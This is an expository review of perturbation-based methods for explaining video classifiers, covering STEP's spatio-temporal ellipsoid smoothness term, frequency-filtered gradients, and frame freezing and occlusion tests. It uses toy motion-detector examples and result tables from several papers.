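In a video, the evidence for a class is located in time as well as space. A direct way to find both locations is to give every frame its own mask and optimise all the masks together. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* and found that the masks were biased towards the ends of the clip. They then added a term that joins the kept regions across neighbouring frames, and called the resulting method Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation (STEP).

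### Two kinds of video network

The researchers tested two networks that handle time differently. The first, R(2+1)D, is a three-dimensional convolutional network. An ordinary convolution slides a small filter across a picture and responds wherever a certain pattern occurs. A three-dimensional convolution also slides through time, covering three frames at once in this network, so it can respond to movement. *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced R(2+1)D, which splits each of these convolutions into a filter over space followed by a filter over time. The split network made fewer errors than an unsplit one with about as many parameters.

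R(2+1)D also halves the number of time positions three times, so a 16-frame clip has only two positions left in the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM computes its map from that layer, so it can produce only two different maps for the 16 frames. A search over masks for the input frames doesn't have this limit.

The second network comes from *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2017). It runs the image network VGG16 on each frame separately and feeds the results in order to an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal memory at every step. Only the LSTM combines information from different frames. Li and colleagues averaged the class probabilities that the LSTM gives after each of the 16 frames. The same 2017 paper also introduces EB-R, an attribution method for this kind of network that passes the score back through the LSTM and then through VGG16 in a single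 backward pass.

For both networks, Li and colleagues cut each clip into 16 equal segments and took one frame from each, so neighbouring frames in a ten-second clip are about 0.6 seconds apart.

The clips came from two collections. UCF101-24 covers 24 activities, such as skateboarding, with boxes drawn around the people performing them. The researchers tested 120 of its videos, five per class. EPIC-Kitchens contains first-person recordings of cooking, which they used for two tasks, naming the object (EPIC-Object) and naming the action (EPIC-Action), with 100 clips for each.

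### One budget for all frames

The direct extension, EP-3D, sets a single area for the whole video:

M_v = argmax Φ(M⊗X), over all M with ‖M‖₁ = vTHW

Here X is the video, M is the stack of masks, T is the number of frames, H and W are their height and width, and v is the fraction of the video to keep. The sorted area loss works as before, except that it sorts the mask values of all frames in one list.

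A clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels, has 200,704 pixels. At v = 0.1 the search may keep about 20,070 of them, the equivalent of 1.6 frames. It can keep a tenth of every frame, or one entire frame and part of another. The score is the class probability, whereas Fong and colleagues used the raw class score. The perturbation mixes each frame with one blurred copy of itself.

Each mask is smooth across its own frame because it is built from a coarse 16 by 16 grid and the 2019 kernel, but no part of the objective links one mask to the next. In one frame of a kitchen clip labelled "cupboard", EP-3D kept a red object with no obvious connection to the cupboard.

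The kernel also limits how the search can distribute a small mask across frames. With TorchRay's default width, the smallest sharp disc covers about 1,640 pixels, so one disc in each of the 16 frames would take up 13% of the clip. At v = 0.02, the lowest value in the experiments, the mask has room for two or three discs in total. A mask that small has to leave most frames fully blurred or keep its regions only partly in focus.

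Li and colleagues found that EP-3D's masks were biased towards certain frames. The masks preserved more area in the first and last frames on R(2+1)D, and in the early frames on the LSTM network. A viewer who trusted such a mask would conclude that the network recognised the action from the start of the clip.

The researchers don't explain the bias, but redundancy between frames probably contributes. In *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, Wijayasingha (2026) removed the least important frames one by one, filling each gap with a copy of a nearby kept frame. Several sets that shared no frames could each preserve a network's prediction. A slight asymmetry in the gradients can then determine which frames the search keeps, as with tied patches in a still image.

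In the LSTM network, an early frame affects all the later predictions in the average, while the last frame affects only one. This could lead the search to favour early frames. However, Li and colleagues blocked gradients between the LSTM's steps to make training easier, and if the block was still in place during the search, each frame's gradient reflected only its own step. A user can test for positional bias by cutting the clip at different points. If the mask always keeps frames at the ends of the new clip, position matters more than content.

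On average, R(2+1)D needed 6.4% of an EPIC-Object clip and 17.0% of a UCF101-24 video to keep its original probability, while the LSTM network needed 15.7% and 28.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that a frame with too little in focus gives VGG16 almost no features to pass on, so the LSTM network needs something in focus in many frames.

Comparing the networks is more informative than comparing the collections. The networks named the correct object in only 57% and 55% of the EPIC-Object kitchen clips, but they were right on nearly all the UCF101-24 videos. If the label's original probability is low, a small region can easily match it. The small fractions for EPIC-Object may therefore partly reflect weak predictions.

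### Building a tube from ellipsoids

One simple remedy is to penalise differences between the masks of neighbouring frames. Li and colleagues rejected this because it pushes all the masks towards the same shape, so the kept region can no longer follow a moving object.

*Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the work, aims instead for a mask that follows a moving object. When the frames are stacked like a pack of cards, the region covering the object forms a tube that bends as the object moves. No fixed formula describes every such tube, but many small pieces of one fixed shape can approximate any of them. Li, Wang and colleagues chose an ellipsoid for the pieces and report that a cylinder works about as well.

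The kernel K is a small block of positions in space and time. A position (t, i, j) in the block belongs to the ellipsoid if

(2t/(T_K − 1) − 1)² + (2i/(H_K − 1) − 1)² + (2j/(W_K − 1) − 1)² ≤ 1

where T_K is the length of the block in frames and H_K and W_K are its height and width in pixels. Convolving the masks with K means placing the ellipsoid at many points in the video and averaging the mask values inside it each time. An average of 1 means that the mask keeps everything in that ellipsoid. STEP then applies the sorted loss to these averages:

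L_K(M) = ‖vecsort(M∗K) − r_v′‖²

In the target vector r_v′, a fraction v′ of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros. The loss is low when a few ellipsoids are almost full and the others are almost empty.

The effect is easier to see with one pixel over eight frames, of which the mask may keep three. A window of three frames replaces the ellipsoid and can run past both ends of the clip, where missing frames count as 0. This gives ten averages, one for each position of the window. The journal version scales the target to allow for the extra positions, so here three of the ten averages should be 1.

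| Frames kept | The ten averages | Area loss | Loss on the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1, 4 and 7 | nine of 1/3 and one of 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The area loss is the same for both masks, but the new loss clearly favours the one that keeps consecutive frames. (The conference paper instead divides the number of kept values by the size of the kernel, which sets the target at one full window. The losses are then 1.11 and 1.33, so the preference is weaker.)

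As with the area loss, the class score influences where the full ellipsoids go. Suppose a dog runs slowly from left to right. One ellipsoid can cover the dog's position in frames 1 to 8, a second one 11 pixels further right can cover frames 5 to 12, and a third another 11 pixels to the right can cover frames 9 to 16. Together, these stationary ellipsoids form a slanted tube.

A fast dog is harder to follow. If it crosses a quarter of the picture between two sampled frames, its positions don't overlap, and the dog alone can't fill an ellipsoid. The mask must then include a long strip of ground as well, or the loss will be higher. Frames sampled from a ten-second clip are about 0.6 seconds apart, so this will happen often.

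The conference paper uses a kernel of 11 by 11 pixels and seven frames. The journal version uses eight frames and moves the kernel 11 pixels at a time across the picture and one frame at a time through the clip. An ellipsoid with the same width and height and a length of eight frames contains 352 mask values, but only one is in its first frame and one in its last.

The new term has very little direct control over the first and last frames of the clip, which is where EP-3D goes wrong on R(2+1)D. The journal version's scaling formula assumes that the kernel runs past the ends of the clip, but its experiments use no padding. As a result, at each location, the first frame contributes one mask value to one average, while a frame in the middle contributes 352 values spread over eight averages. Padding the clip in time would correct this imbalance.

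The complete objective in the journal version is

M_v = argmax ( Φ(M⊗X) − λ₁L_S(M) − λ₂L_K(M) )

where L_S is the sorted area loss. The researchers start with λ₂ much smaller than λ₁ and raise it to a comparable value after the first few iterations. This brings back some of the problem that Fong and colleagues had removed, because λ₂ trades the shape of the region against the score. Even the better mask in the example has a loss of 0.44 on its averages.

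### What the added term gains

The main test was the pointing game, applied to each frame that has a labelled box. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies within 7 pixels of the box. Li and colleagues compared STEP with Grad-CAM, EB-R and two simpler ways of making EP-3D smoother in time. One gives every frame the same area. The other averages each cell of the coarse grids with its neighbours in time, using Gaussian weights over one, two or three frames on either side. The table gives the percentage of hits, using the best of the three Gaussian widths for the averaging method.

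| Method | UCF101-24, R(2+1)D | UCF101-24, LSTM | EPIC-Object, R(2+1)D | EPIC-Object, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.5 | 35.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| EB-R | – | 46.5 | – | 6.9 |
| EP-3D | 47.6 | 47.2 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| EP-3D, equal area per frame | 47.4 | 53.2 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| EP-3D, Gaussian smoothing | 50.3 | 54.3 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| STEP | 56.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

STEP's clearest gain is on UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D, where it raises the score from 47.6% to 56.7%, compared with 50.3% for Gaussian smoothing. On the LSTM network, both simpler methods beat STEP. Giving each frame an equal share suits a network that processes frames one at a time, and it needs no extra term. The Gaussian result has a small advantage because it is the best of three widths tested on the same videos.

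The scores for kitchen objects are too low for the differences between them to mean much. The objects are small and the camera moves quickly. The journal version adds that the boxes are not very accurate.

The gain on UCF101-24 also appears in a test with more videos. In the journal version, Li and colleagues tested 910 videos and replaced VGG16 with ResNet-50 in the LSTM network. STEP scored 56.1% with R(2+1)D and 53.1% with the LSTM network, while the best of the nine other attribution methods reached 48.3% and 46.9%. This comparison leaves out EP-3D and Gaussian smoothing, so it supports STEP as a whole but doesn't show how much the ellipsoids contribute.

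STEP had a smaller lead in an outside test. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2023), in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, ran it with its default settings on a larger R(2+1)D network. It scored 69.2%, against 67.6% for Grad-CAM and 72.0% for plain occlusion with a small box. Their own method, which scored 78.5%, places rectangles on the first frame and moves each one with the optical flow, an estimate of how far every pixel moves from one frame to the next. It then covers groups of rectangles that move alike and records how the network's score changes.

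The flow gives the shape of the tube, so there is no need to search for it. On a related network, the method took 0.7 seconds per video, compared with 18.7 seconds for STEP. But the method can only test tubes that follow visible movement.

Li and colleagues tested timing with a temporal version of the pointing game. They joined part of each EPIC-Action clip to neighbouring footage without the action and counted a hit when the frame with the highest value fell within the action.

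| Method | R(2+1)D | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| EB-R | – | 57 |
| EP-3D | 34 | 31 |
| EP-3D, Gaussian smoothing | 46 | 47 |
| STEP | 47 | 49 |

Smoothing in time clearly helps. With 100 clips, however, STEP leads Gaussian smoothing by one clip on R(2+1)D and two on the LSTM network. EB-R beats both on the LSTM network, but it works only on networks whose layers fit its backward rules.

None of these figures is reported with the score for random guessing. When Bargal and colleagues ran the temporal game on a different dataset, choosing a frame at random scored 57.3% and the contrastive version of their method scored 65.1%. Li and colleagues don't report how much of each joined video the action filled in the EPIC-Action test. If it filled half, a random frame would score 50%, and STEP would be no better than chance. The test does show that STEP recovers much of the accuracy lost to the bias towards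 end frames, but it is weak evidence that STEP finds the right moment.

### How long the ellipsoid should be

The journal version also varies the length of the ellipsoid. Li and colleagues measured the result with the insertion score because they judged the deletion score less reliable. A length of 0 means the search runs without the ellipsoid term.

| Length in frames | UCF101-24, R(2+1)D | UCF101-24, LSTM | EPIC-Object, R(2+1)D | EPIC-Object, LSTM |
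|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.761 | 0.566 | 0.448 | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.802 | 0.575 | 0.505 | 0.453 |
| 8 | 0.805 | 0.575 | 0.520 | 0.455 |
| 11 | 0.800 | 0.573 | 0.509 | 0.446 |
| 14 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.426 |

With R(2+1)D, any length from 5 to 11 gives most of the benefit, so the exact value isn't critical. At 14 frames an ellipsoid spans nearly the whole clip, and the mask has to stay almost still to fill it. With the LSTM network, the term adds about 0.01 on UCF101-24 and nothing on EPIC-Object, where the longest ellipsoid does noticeable harm. (A second version of the score, which inserts irregular patches of similar colour instead of squares, does show a gain of 0.02 for EPIC-Object at a length of 8.)

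The difference between the networks makes sense because R(2+1)D compares neighbouring frames directly, so its temporal filters can respond to a region flickering on and off. VGG16 processes each frame separately, so flicker can affect only the LSTM that follows it.

*Disentangling Where and When* later adopts the term with a much flatter ellipsoid, three frames long and 31 pixels wide, and uses STEP as a baseline.

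### Filtering the gradient by frequency

*Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2021) introduces F-EP, which makes masks consistent over time without giving them a preferred shape. F-EP keeps the objective of extremal perturbation but filters the gradient before each update.

The filter uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an array of numbers as a sum of cosine waves. Low frequencies describe broad, gradual changes, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Here the array covers height, width and time, so a mask that flickers from frame to frame has strong high frequencies in time. Each step of the search goes as follows:

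1. Compute the gradient of the objective for every mask value.
2. Transform it into frequencies.
3. Keep the lowest fraction r_l along each of the three axes, and optionally everything in the highest fraction r_h along any axis. Set the rest to zero.
4. Transform the result back and use it to update the mask.

The transform is linear, so adding up filtered gradients gives the same result as filtering their sum. Lin and colleagues conclude that filtering the gradients is equivalent to filtering the mask. This holds only while the mask values stay between 0 and 1 without clipping, because clipping reintroduces high frequencies.

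The researchers say that low frequencies keep the mask on the person or object, while some high frequencies add detail that matters to the network. But their settings for R(2+1)D on UCF101-24, r_l = 0.5 and r_h = 0.2, fit this account less well than the researchers suggest. The filter keeps frequencies in the lower half along all three axes, which make up 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the total. It also keeps those in the top fifth along any axis, which make up 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. Most of the frequencies that pass are therefore high, and the filter removes a band in the middle.

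Lin and colleagues report two measures on UCF101-24 that give conflicting results. Accuracy is the share of masked videos that the network still classifies correctly. Overlap counts the pixels inside the labelled boxes where the mask exceeds a threshold. They tested R(2+1)D and TSM, a network that uses ordinary two-dimensional convolutions and shifts some of its features between neighbouring frames. All figures are percentages.

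| Method | R(2+1)D, accuracy | R(2+1)D, overlap | TSM, accuracy | TSM, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.1 | 28.9 | 11.2 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 58.3 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 17.4 |
| EP-3D | 61.7 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 70.6 |
| STEP | 67.1 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 73.9 |
| F-EP | 73.4 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 74.6 |

F-EP scores best on both measures with R(2+1)D. On TSM, Grad-CAM++ preserves the prediction more often than F-EP (74.8% against 71.0%) but overlaps far less with the boxes (17.4% against 74.6%). Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the videos. Many UCF101 activities have a typical setting, which a network can recognise without relying on the person. If it does, a map of the background would be the more faithful explanation, and a high overlap with the person would count against F-EP.

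The overlap measure may also explain part of the gap. A heat map can have moderate values over much of the frame, all below the threshold. It then lets much of the video through, which helps accuracy, but counts as hardly overlapping the box. The masks from extremal perturbation are nearly binary, so thresholding changes them little. The printed formula also has no penalty for keeping pixels outside the box, so a mask that kept the entire video would get the highest possible overlap.

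F-EP's results on kitchen objects depend heavily on r_l. With R(2+1)D, F-EP reaches an overlap of 67.8% at r_l = 0.7 with no high frequencies, compared with 61.0% for STEP and 58.0% for EP-3D. In the supplement, F-EP's overlap is 62.7% at r_l = 0.6 and 63.5% at 0.8, so most of its lead over STEP disappears at those values. Grad-CAM has the highest accuracy on these clips, 48.0% compared with 44.4% for F-EP.

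Lin and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can reduce faithfulness. In one example, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1.0 when the video is masked by plain extremal perturbation, but 0.85 when it is masked by F-EP. The plain mask is harder to read because it includes patches of background and only part of the moving person, but it better identifies what keeps the score high.

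In the kitchen clips, the labelled object is often out of view for part of a clip, yet F-EP marks a region in every frame. In one clip it follows a cupboard correctly, then highlights a closet in a frame where the cupboard is not visible. STEP's ellipsoids rely on a similar assumption, because they favour evidence that stays in one place for several frames. If a network recognises an action from two separate moments, a correct mask would have two short, unconnected regions, but both methods would tend to smooth them away.

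## Why regional blurring misses or invents motion

Extremal perturbation suits evidence that the preserved pixels contain on their own. Motion is a relation between frames, and a very small detector is enough to show how the method goes wrong. The detector takes a clip of two frames, x₁ and x₂, each a row of five pixels, and scores movement to the right:

score = Σ x₁(u)·x₂(u+1) − Σ x₁(u)·x₂(u−1)

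The sum with u+1 counts bright pixels that have a bright pixel one place to their right in the next frame. The sum with u−1 counts those that have one a place to their left. Both sums skip positions outside the row.

| Clip and edit | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving dot, unedited | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Moving dot, second frame black | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Moving dot, first frame black | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 |
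| Moving dot, second frame frozen | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Row of ones, unedited | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Row of ones, faded to black except for one pixel per frame | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

Each frame of the moving dot scores 0 on its own, so the evidence for motion comes from the two frames together. Freezing the second frame (replacing it with a copy of the first) removes the motion but leaves a dot in view. A frozen clip always scores 0 here because its two sums are equal.

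Nothing moves in the row of ones, but a mask can create motion by keeping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 and fading everything else to black. The result is identical to the moving dot input. A search that maximises the score will favour such masks, and it can reach a higher score of 2 by keeping pixels 1 and 2 and then pixels 2 and 3.

### What blur leaves and what it adds

Blurring is safer than blacking out pixels in this example. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, and repeats the border pixels at the ends of the row. Blurring then leaves the row of ones unchanged, so no mask can make it appear to move.

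Blur can still invent motion where the scene has texture. Suppose a dot stays at pixel 3 in both frames, and the mask keeps the whole first frame but only pixels 1 and 2 of the second, blurring the rest. The second frame becomes (0, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0), because the blur spreads the dot to the right while the mask stops it from spreading to the left. The detector gives this clip a score of 0.25, although the dot never moved.

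Blur can also fail to remove real motion. If we blur both frames of the moving dot completely, they become (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), which still score 0.31. Li and colleagues blur each frame of a clip separately, so a large moving object outside the mask remains visible as a moving smudge. A network that responds to the object's movement can still detect some of it whatever the mask preserves, so the optimal area can come out too small. STEP's smoothness term discourages regions that switch on and off, which should reduce invented motion, but it doesn't remove the real motion that remains after blurring.

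### Evidence that no region contains

The motion detector's best two-pixel mask for the moving dot keeps the dot in each frame. A classifier that multiplies the total brightness of one frame by that of the other also scores the moving dot 1 and gets the same mask, although its score doesn't depend on movement. Replacing the second frame with a copy of the first distinguishes the two classifiers, because the motion detector's score drops to 0 and the brightness classifier's stays at 1.

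Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to heat maps over space and time in general in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*. They also discuss an earlier attempt to isolate motion, which filled the input with copies of a single frame. Any relevance in the resulting map had to be spatial, so subtracting it from the original map was supposed to leave the contribution of motion. Hiley and colleagues object that the network was never trained on such inputs and that the subtraction produces negative relevance.

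Their own method keeps only the parts of a finished heat map where values change sharply from one frame to the next. They tested it on 1,010 videos from UCF101, using optical flow to determine which pixels moved. Filtering raised the share of marked pixels that were moving from 28% to 36% for Grad-CAM, and from 28% to 41% for deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the score back through the network.

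This shows that the marked pixels moved, but the network may have used them for something other than their motion. A heat map can also change over time without motion causing the change. EP-3D's masks put much more area in some frames than in others, and the filter would treat those jumps as relevant motion. A wheel turning in one place might get a steady map, which the filter would discard.

Another way to test for motion is to change the order of the frames. *Temporal Preservation over Processing*, a 2026 paper on video detectors, proposes shuffling all but the last frame in clips whose label belongs to that frame. If accuracy stays high, the model depends mainly on the labelled frame, and if accuracy falls, the model relies on the order. Shuffling doesn't remove motion, though. Swapping the two frames of the moving dot gives a score of −1, because the dot now moves left.

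### Frames that lower the score

The proofs in *Disentangling Where and When* assume that revealing more of a clip never lowers the network's confidence in the class, much as Fong and colleagues expected for pictures. The row of ones violates this assumption, since revealing two pixels gives a score of 1 and revealing all ten gives a score of 0.

Real networks violate it too. In *Play Fair*, Price and Damen (2020) measured how much each frame contributes to a class score using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a reward among players. A frame's value is the average change in the score when it is added to a selection of the other frames. To avoid having to fill gaps, they used networks that accept clips of different lengths, including TRN, which compares the features of frames sampled from across the clip.

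They tested these networks on Something-Something V2, about 220,000 short clips of people handling objects. Its 174 labels describe the action without naming the object, as in "putting something onto something", so recognising the object does little to identify the label.

On average, four of the eight frames in a clip lowered the score of the correct class. Dropping four frames in order of their Shapley values raised TRN's accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% when the frames were ordered by Grad-CAM. TRN kept its accuracy even with six of the eight frames removed. These gains depend on knowing the correct label in advance, so dropping frames this way can't improve predictions in practice.

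In one of Wijayasingha's examples, a person puts an object into a backpack and takes it out again. The clip is labelled "pretending to put something into something", but V-JEPA 2, a large video network, predicted "stuffing something into something" and gave the correct class a probability of 0.09. When Wijayasingha kept only a few frames, including one in which the object comes back out, the probability of the correct class rose to 0.91.

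Shapley values have a limitation too, because they divide the score among the frames without showing whether the frames contribute jointly or independently. In the moving-dot clip, each frame gets a value of 1/2, since adding it to the other raises the score from 0 to 1. Each frame also gets 1/2 when a classifier averages the brightness of the two frames, even though each then contributes without the other.

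Evidence for a class can also be that something doesn't happen. Price and Damen found that the last frames matter most for "plugging something into something", and explain that these frames rule out a similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again. A mask over the plug in those frames would suggest that the plug's appearance matters, rather than the fact that it stays in place.

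### One score for the whole clip

The search uses one score per clip, which for the LSTM network is an average over 16 time steps. Suppose the network gives the action a probability of 0.1 for the first eight steps and 0.9 for the last eight, because the action happens halfway through. A masked clip that produces 0.9 first and 0.1 afterwards has the same average of 0.5, so it passes the same threshold even though the action's probability is now low at the end.

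A user can check this by plotting the probability at every step for the original clip and the masked one. If the timing matters, the user could instead optimise the mask to reproduce the whole curve, or to maximise the probability at a chosen step. A network such as R(2+1)D gives one prediction for all 16 frames, so it produces no such curve. The user could only get one by running the network on shorter stretches of the video, which changes the input again.

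### Continuity the network may not need

Li and colleagues justify STEP's smoothness term by arguing that discriminative information in a video usually lasts for a while and doesn't jump between neighbouring frames. Their argument is about videos, and a network may use them differently. For one clip of a camera approaching an object, Wijayasingha found that two frames were sufficient, one with the object far away and one with it closer. STEP's term would push the mask to cover the frames in between as well.

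Price and Damen found that when they replaced a frame with one from up to three places away, its Shapley value changed only gradually with the distance. This shows only that neighbouring frames are interchangeable, although it seems to support the smoothness term. If either of two frames will do, the network doesn't need both, but a continuous mask keeps both.

STEP's results on Something-Something V2 show the problem. Li and colleagues trained networks on the 25 labels with the most videos and tested attribution methods on 1,000 clips. The table gives insertion scores, where higher is better. "Squares" and "irregular" describe the shape of the pieces the test adds. XRAI divides the clip into segments and ranks each segment by its gradients.

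| Method | R(2+1)D, squares | R(2+1)D, irregular | LSTM, squares | LSTM, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| STEP | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| XRAI | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On R(2+1)D, STEP does much better than a random order but clearly worse than Grad-CAM and XRAI, whose maps hardly change from frame to frame. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite on a dataset that depends on movement. They suggest that 3D convolutional networks may rely more on regions that are continuous in space and time than on separate regions in particular frames.

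STEP's results under different settings partly support this. With squares, its score is 0.355 without the smoothness term, 0.389 with an ellipsoid eight frames long, and 0.393 with one 14 frames long. With irregular pieces, however, the score falls from 0.311 at eight frames to 0.290 at 14.

The test may also favour steady maps. It adds pieces of the video to a fixed background, the average of the training data. If the pieces appear in different places in different frames, they can create false motion, as the mask over the row of ones does. Grad-CAM produces two maps for 16 frames, so the test reveals the same place for many frames in a row and preserves the real motion there. Li and colleagues note that smooth, continuous maps trigger the network's response sooner in this test.

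The insertion metric also puts STEP at a disadvantage. STEP makes its heat map by combining masks that keep at most 20% of the clip, then applying a Gaussian filter. Far from the kept regions, the remaining pixels are ranked almost arbitrarily, but the insertion curve continues until the whole clip is visible. If an action needs half of the frame, STEP will score badly even if its first 20% is well chosen.

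Averaging STEP's maps over all the frames and repeating the test would help separate these explanations. If the score rose to about 0.5, steadiness would account for most of the gap. The current results are weak evidence about how the network recognises motion, but they show that a map with almost no information about timing can win this test.

### Freezing frames instead of blurring them

Freezing is a more direct test for motion. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, adapted the 2017 mask search to choose which frames to freeze. They use 1 for a frozen frame. With 1 meaning kept, as elsewhere here, each edited frame is

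x′ₜ = mₜ·xₜ + (1 − mₜ)·x′ₜ₋₁

so a run of zeros repeats the last kept frame. The search lowers the class score while penalising the number of frozen frames and the breaks between them. After the search, the researchers also reversed the order of the selected frames to see whether direction mattered.

They compared I3D, a three-dimensional convolutional network, with a convolutional LSTM, whose memory keeps the layout of the picture. The table shows some of their examples, with the probability of the predicted class. The hand clapping example comes from KTH Actions, a collection of videos of six simple actions filmed against plain backgrounds.

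| Clip | Network | Original | Frozen | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects pass each other | I3D | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.414 |
| Two objects pass each other | LSTM | 0.788 | 0.392 | 0.537 |
| Moving something up | I3D | 0.804 | 0.016 | 0.667 |
| Moving something up | LSTM | 0.546 | 0.121 | 0.764 |
| Hand clapping | I3D | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
| Hand clapping | LSTM | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

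Clapping looks much the same backwards, so reversing the clapping clip changes nothing. Freezing it destroys I3D's prediction but has no effect on the LSTM, which evidently recognised the clip without the movement that freezing removed.

On 1,575 Something-Something clips of 16 frames, the masks froze an average of 6.2 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the LSTM. Mänttäri and colleagues conclude that I3D responds to shorter events. This comparison is not fully reliable because mask length also depends on the penalty weights, a problem Fong and colleagues set out to remove. Mänttäri and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM's masks were often too short to lower its score fully.

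A drop after freezing doesn't prove that the network used motion, because freezing also removes anything that first appears in the frames it replaces. For example, the network may rely on a frame that shows two passing objects side by side. Freezing the clip just before that moment removes that frame as well as the movement.

Mask values between 0 and 1 cause another problem because they mix a frame with the copy that should replace it. With the moving dot, a value of 0.5 turns the second frame into (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which still scores 0.5. *Disentangling Where and When* warns about this ghosting and restricts its search to using one frame or the other.

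### Boxes that follow the motion

Occlusion also has trouble with movement, because a box that stays in one place covers the dot in one frame and the background in the next. Uchiyama and colleagues avoid this by making the boxes follow the optical flow.

Covering a moving object with a box that follows it tests whether the network needs the object, but can leave the object's motion in place. Suppose a dark dot moves right along a bright row, with frames (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). The detector gives this clip a score of 1. A black box that follows the dot changes nothing, so the only thing moving in the clip appears unimportant. A black box moving the same way over a row of ones would also score 1. Filling the box with values from its surroundings solves the problem in this example because the dot disappears and the score falls to 0. Uchiyama and colleagues do this in a faster version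 of their method, which estimates the change in score from gradients.

An extended paper, *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022), adds newer networks and the larger Kinetics datasets. It subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. With R(2+1)D on UCF101, moving boxes score 0.507, fixed boxes 0.419 and STEP 0.457. On Kinetics-700 the scores are 0.312, 0.301 and 0.259, so following the motion adds very little there.

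The Kinetics-400 table gives STEP the same three figures on SlowFast and TimeSformer, two very different networks. At least one of those entries is probably a copying error, so the table is a poor guide to how STEP performs on newer networks.

### Sufficient frame subsets

Wijayasingha, in October 2026, drops regions altogether and asks which whole frames are enough. The search adapts the backward selection that Carter and colleagues used for pixels:

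1. Start with every frame. Try removing each one, and remove the frame whose loss leaves the network most confident in its prediction.
2. Repeat until no frames are left. The frames removed last matter most.
3. Add frames back in reverse order until the probability has fallen by no more than a chosen fraction of its original value, usually 10%.
4. Set those frames aside and search the rest for another sufficient subset.

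The network still needs a full-length clip, so the search replaces each missing frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame before it, or the nearest one after it if there is none before. Ranking the frames of a 16-frame clip takes 135 runs of the network and no gradients.

On UCF101, the network MC3-18 has an accuracy of 84% with an average of 1.1 of its 16 frames, compared with 85% for full clips. When only one frame is kept, it is repeated 16 times, so the input contains no motion. MC3-18 can therefore make its prediction for most of these videos from appearance alone.

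The 84% accuracy is less surprising than the 1.1 frames. The search keeps adding frames until it nearly restores the original probability, so accuracy is bound to stay close to its original level. The search also picks the most convincing frame out of 16, and a frame chosen at random might not be enough. The chosen frames often give the predicted class a higher probability than the full clip does. For MC3-18, the average increase was 41% relative to the original probability.

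Relying on still pictures makes it hard to distinguish "handstand walking" from "handstand pushups", because single frames of the two activities look very similar. MC3-18 recognises only 20% of the "handstand walking" videos, and it labels nearly 30% of those it gets wrong as "handstand pushups".

The figures for the other networks need more caution because some rows are probably copies. The average subset sizes for r3d-18 on UCF101 and V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something V2 are identical at all six thresholds, from 4.8 frames at the first to 2.5 at the last. In another table, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer have the same results to four decimal places for all eight methods. Different networks are unlikely to match this closely. The results for MC3-18 aren't duplicated like this.

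Even if the figures for Something-Something V2 were correct, they would not show that a network ignores motion in those clips. Keeping three frames turns a clip into three still pictures with two sudden jumps between them, and the network can still use the jumps to detect which way an object moved. How well the kept frames preserve a prediction also depends on the method that chooses them. In *Disentangling Where and When*, the kept frames alone preserved TSM's prediction in only 13% of the clips from this dataset.

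Price and Damen warn that duplicated frames can make a network respond uncharacteristically. Wijayasingha compared several replacements by measuring how far each shifts the network's class probabilities. The table gives this shift as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of probabilities, multiplied by 10,000.

| Replacement for a missing frame | UCF101, MC3-18 | Something-Something V2, V-JEPA 2 |
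|---|---|---|
| Copy of an earlier frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Copy of a later frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Interpolation between neighbours | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |
| Average of the available frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |

Copying an earlier frame disturbs the predictions least on both collections. The comparison doesn't include blur, which extremal perturbation and STEP use, so it doesn't show whether copying is better than blur.

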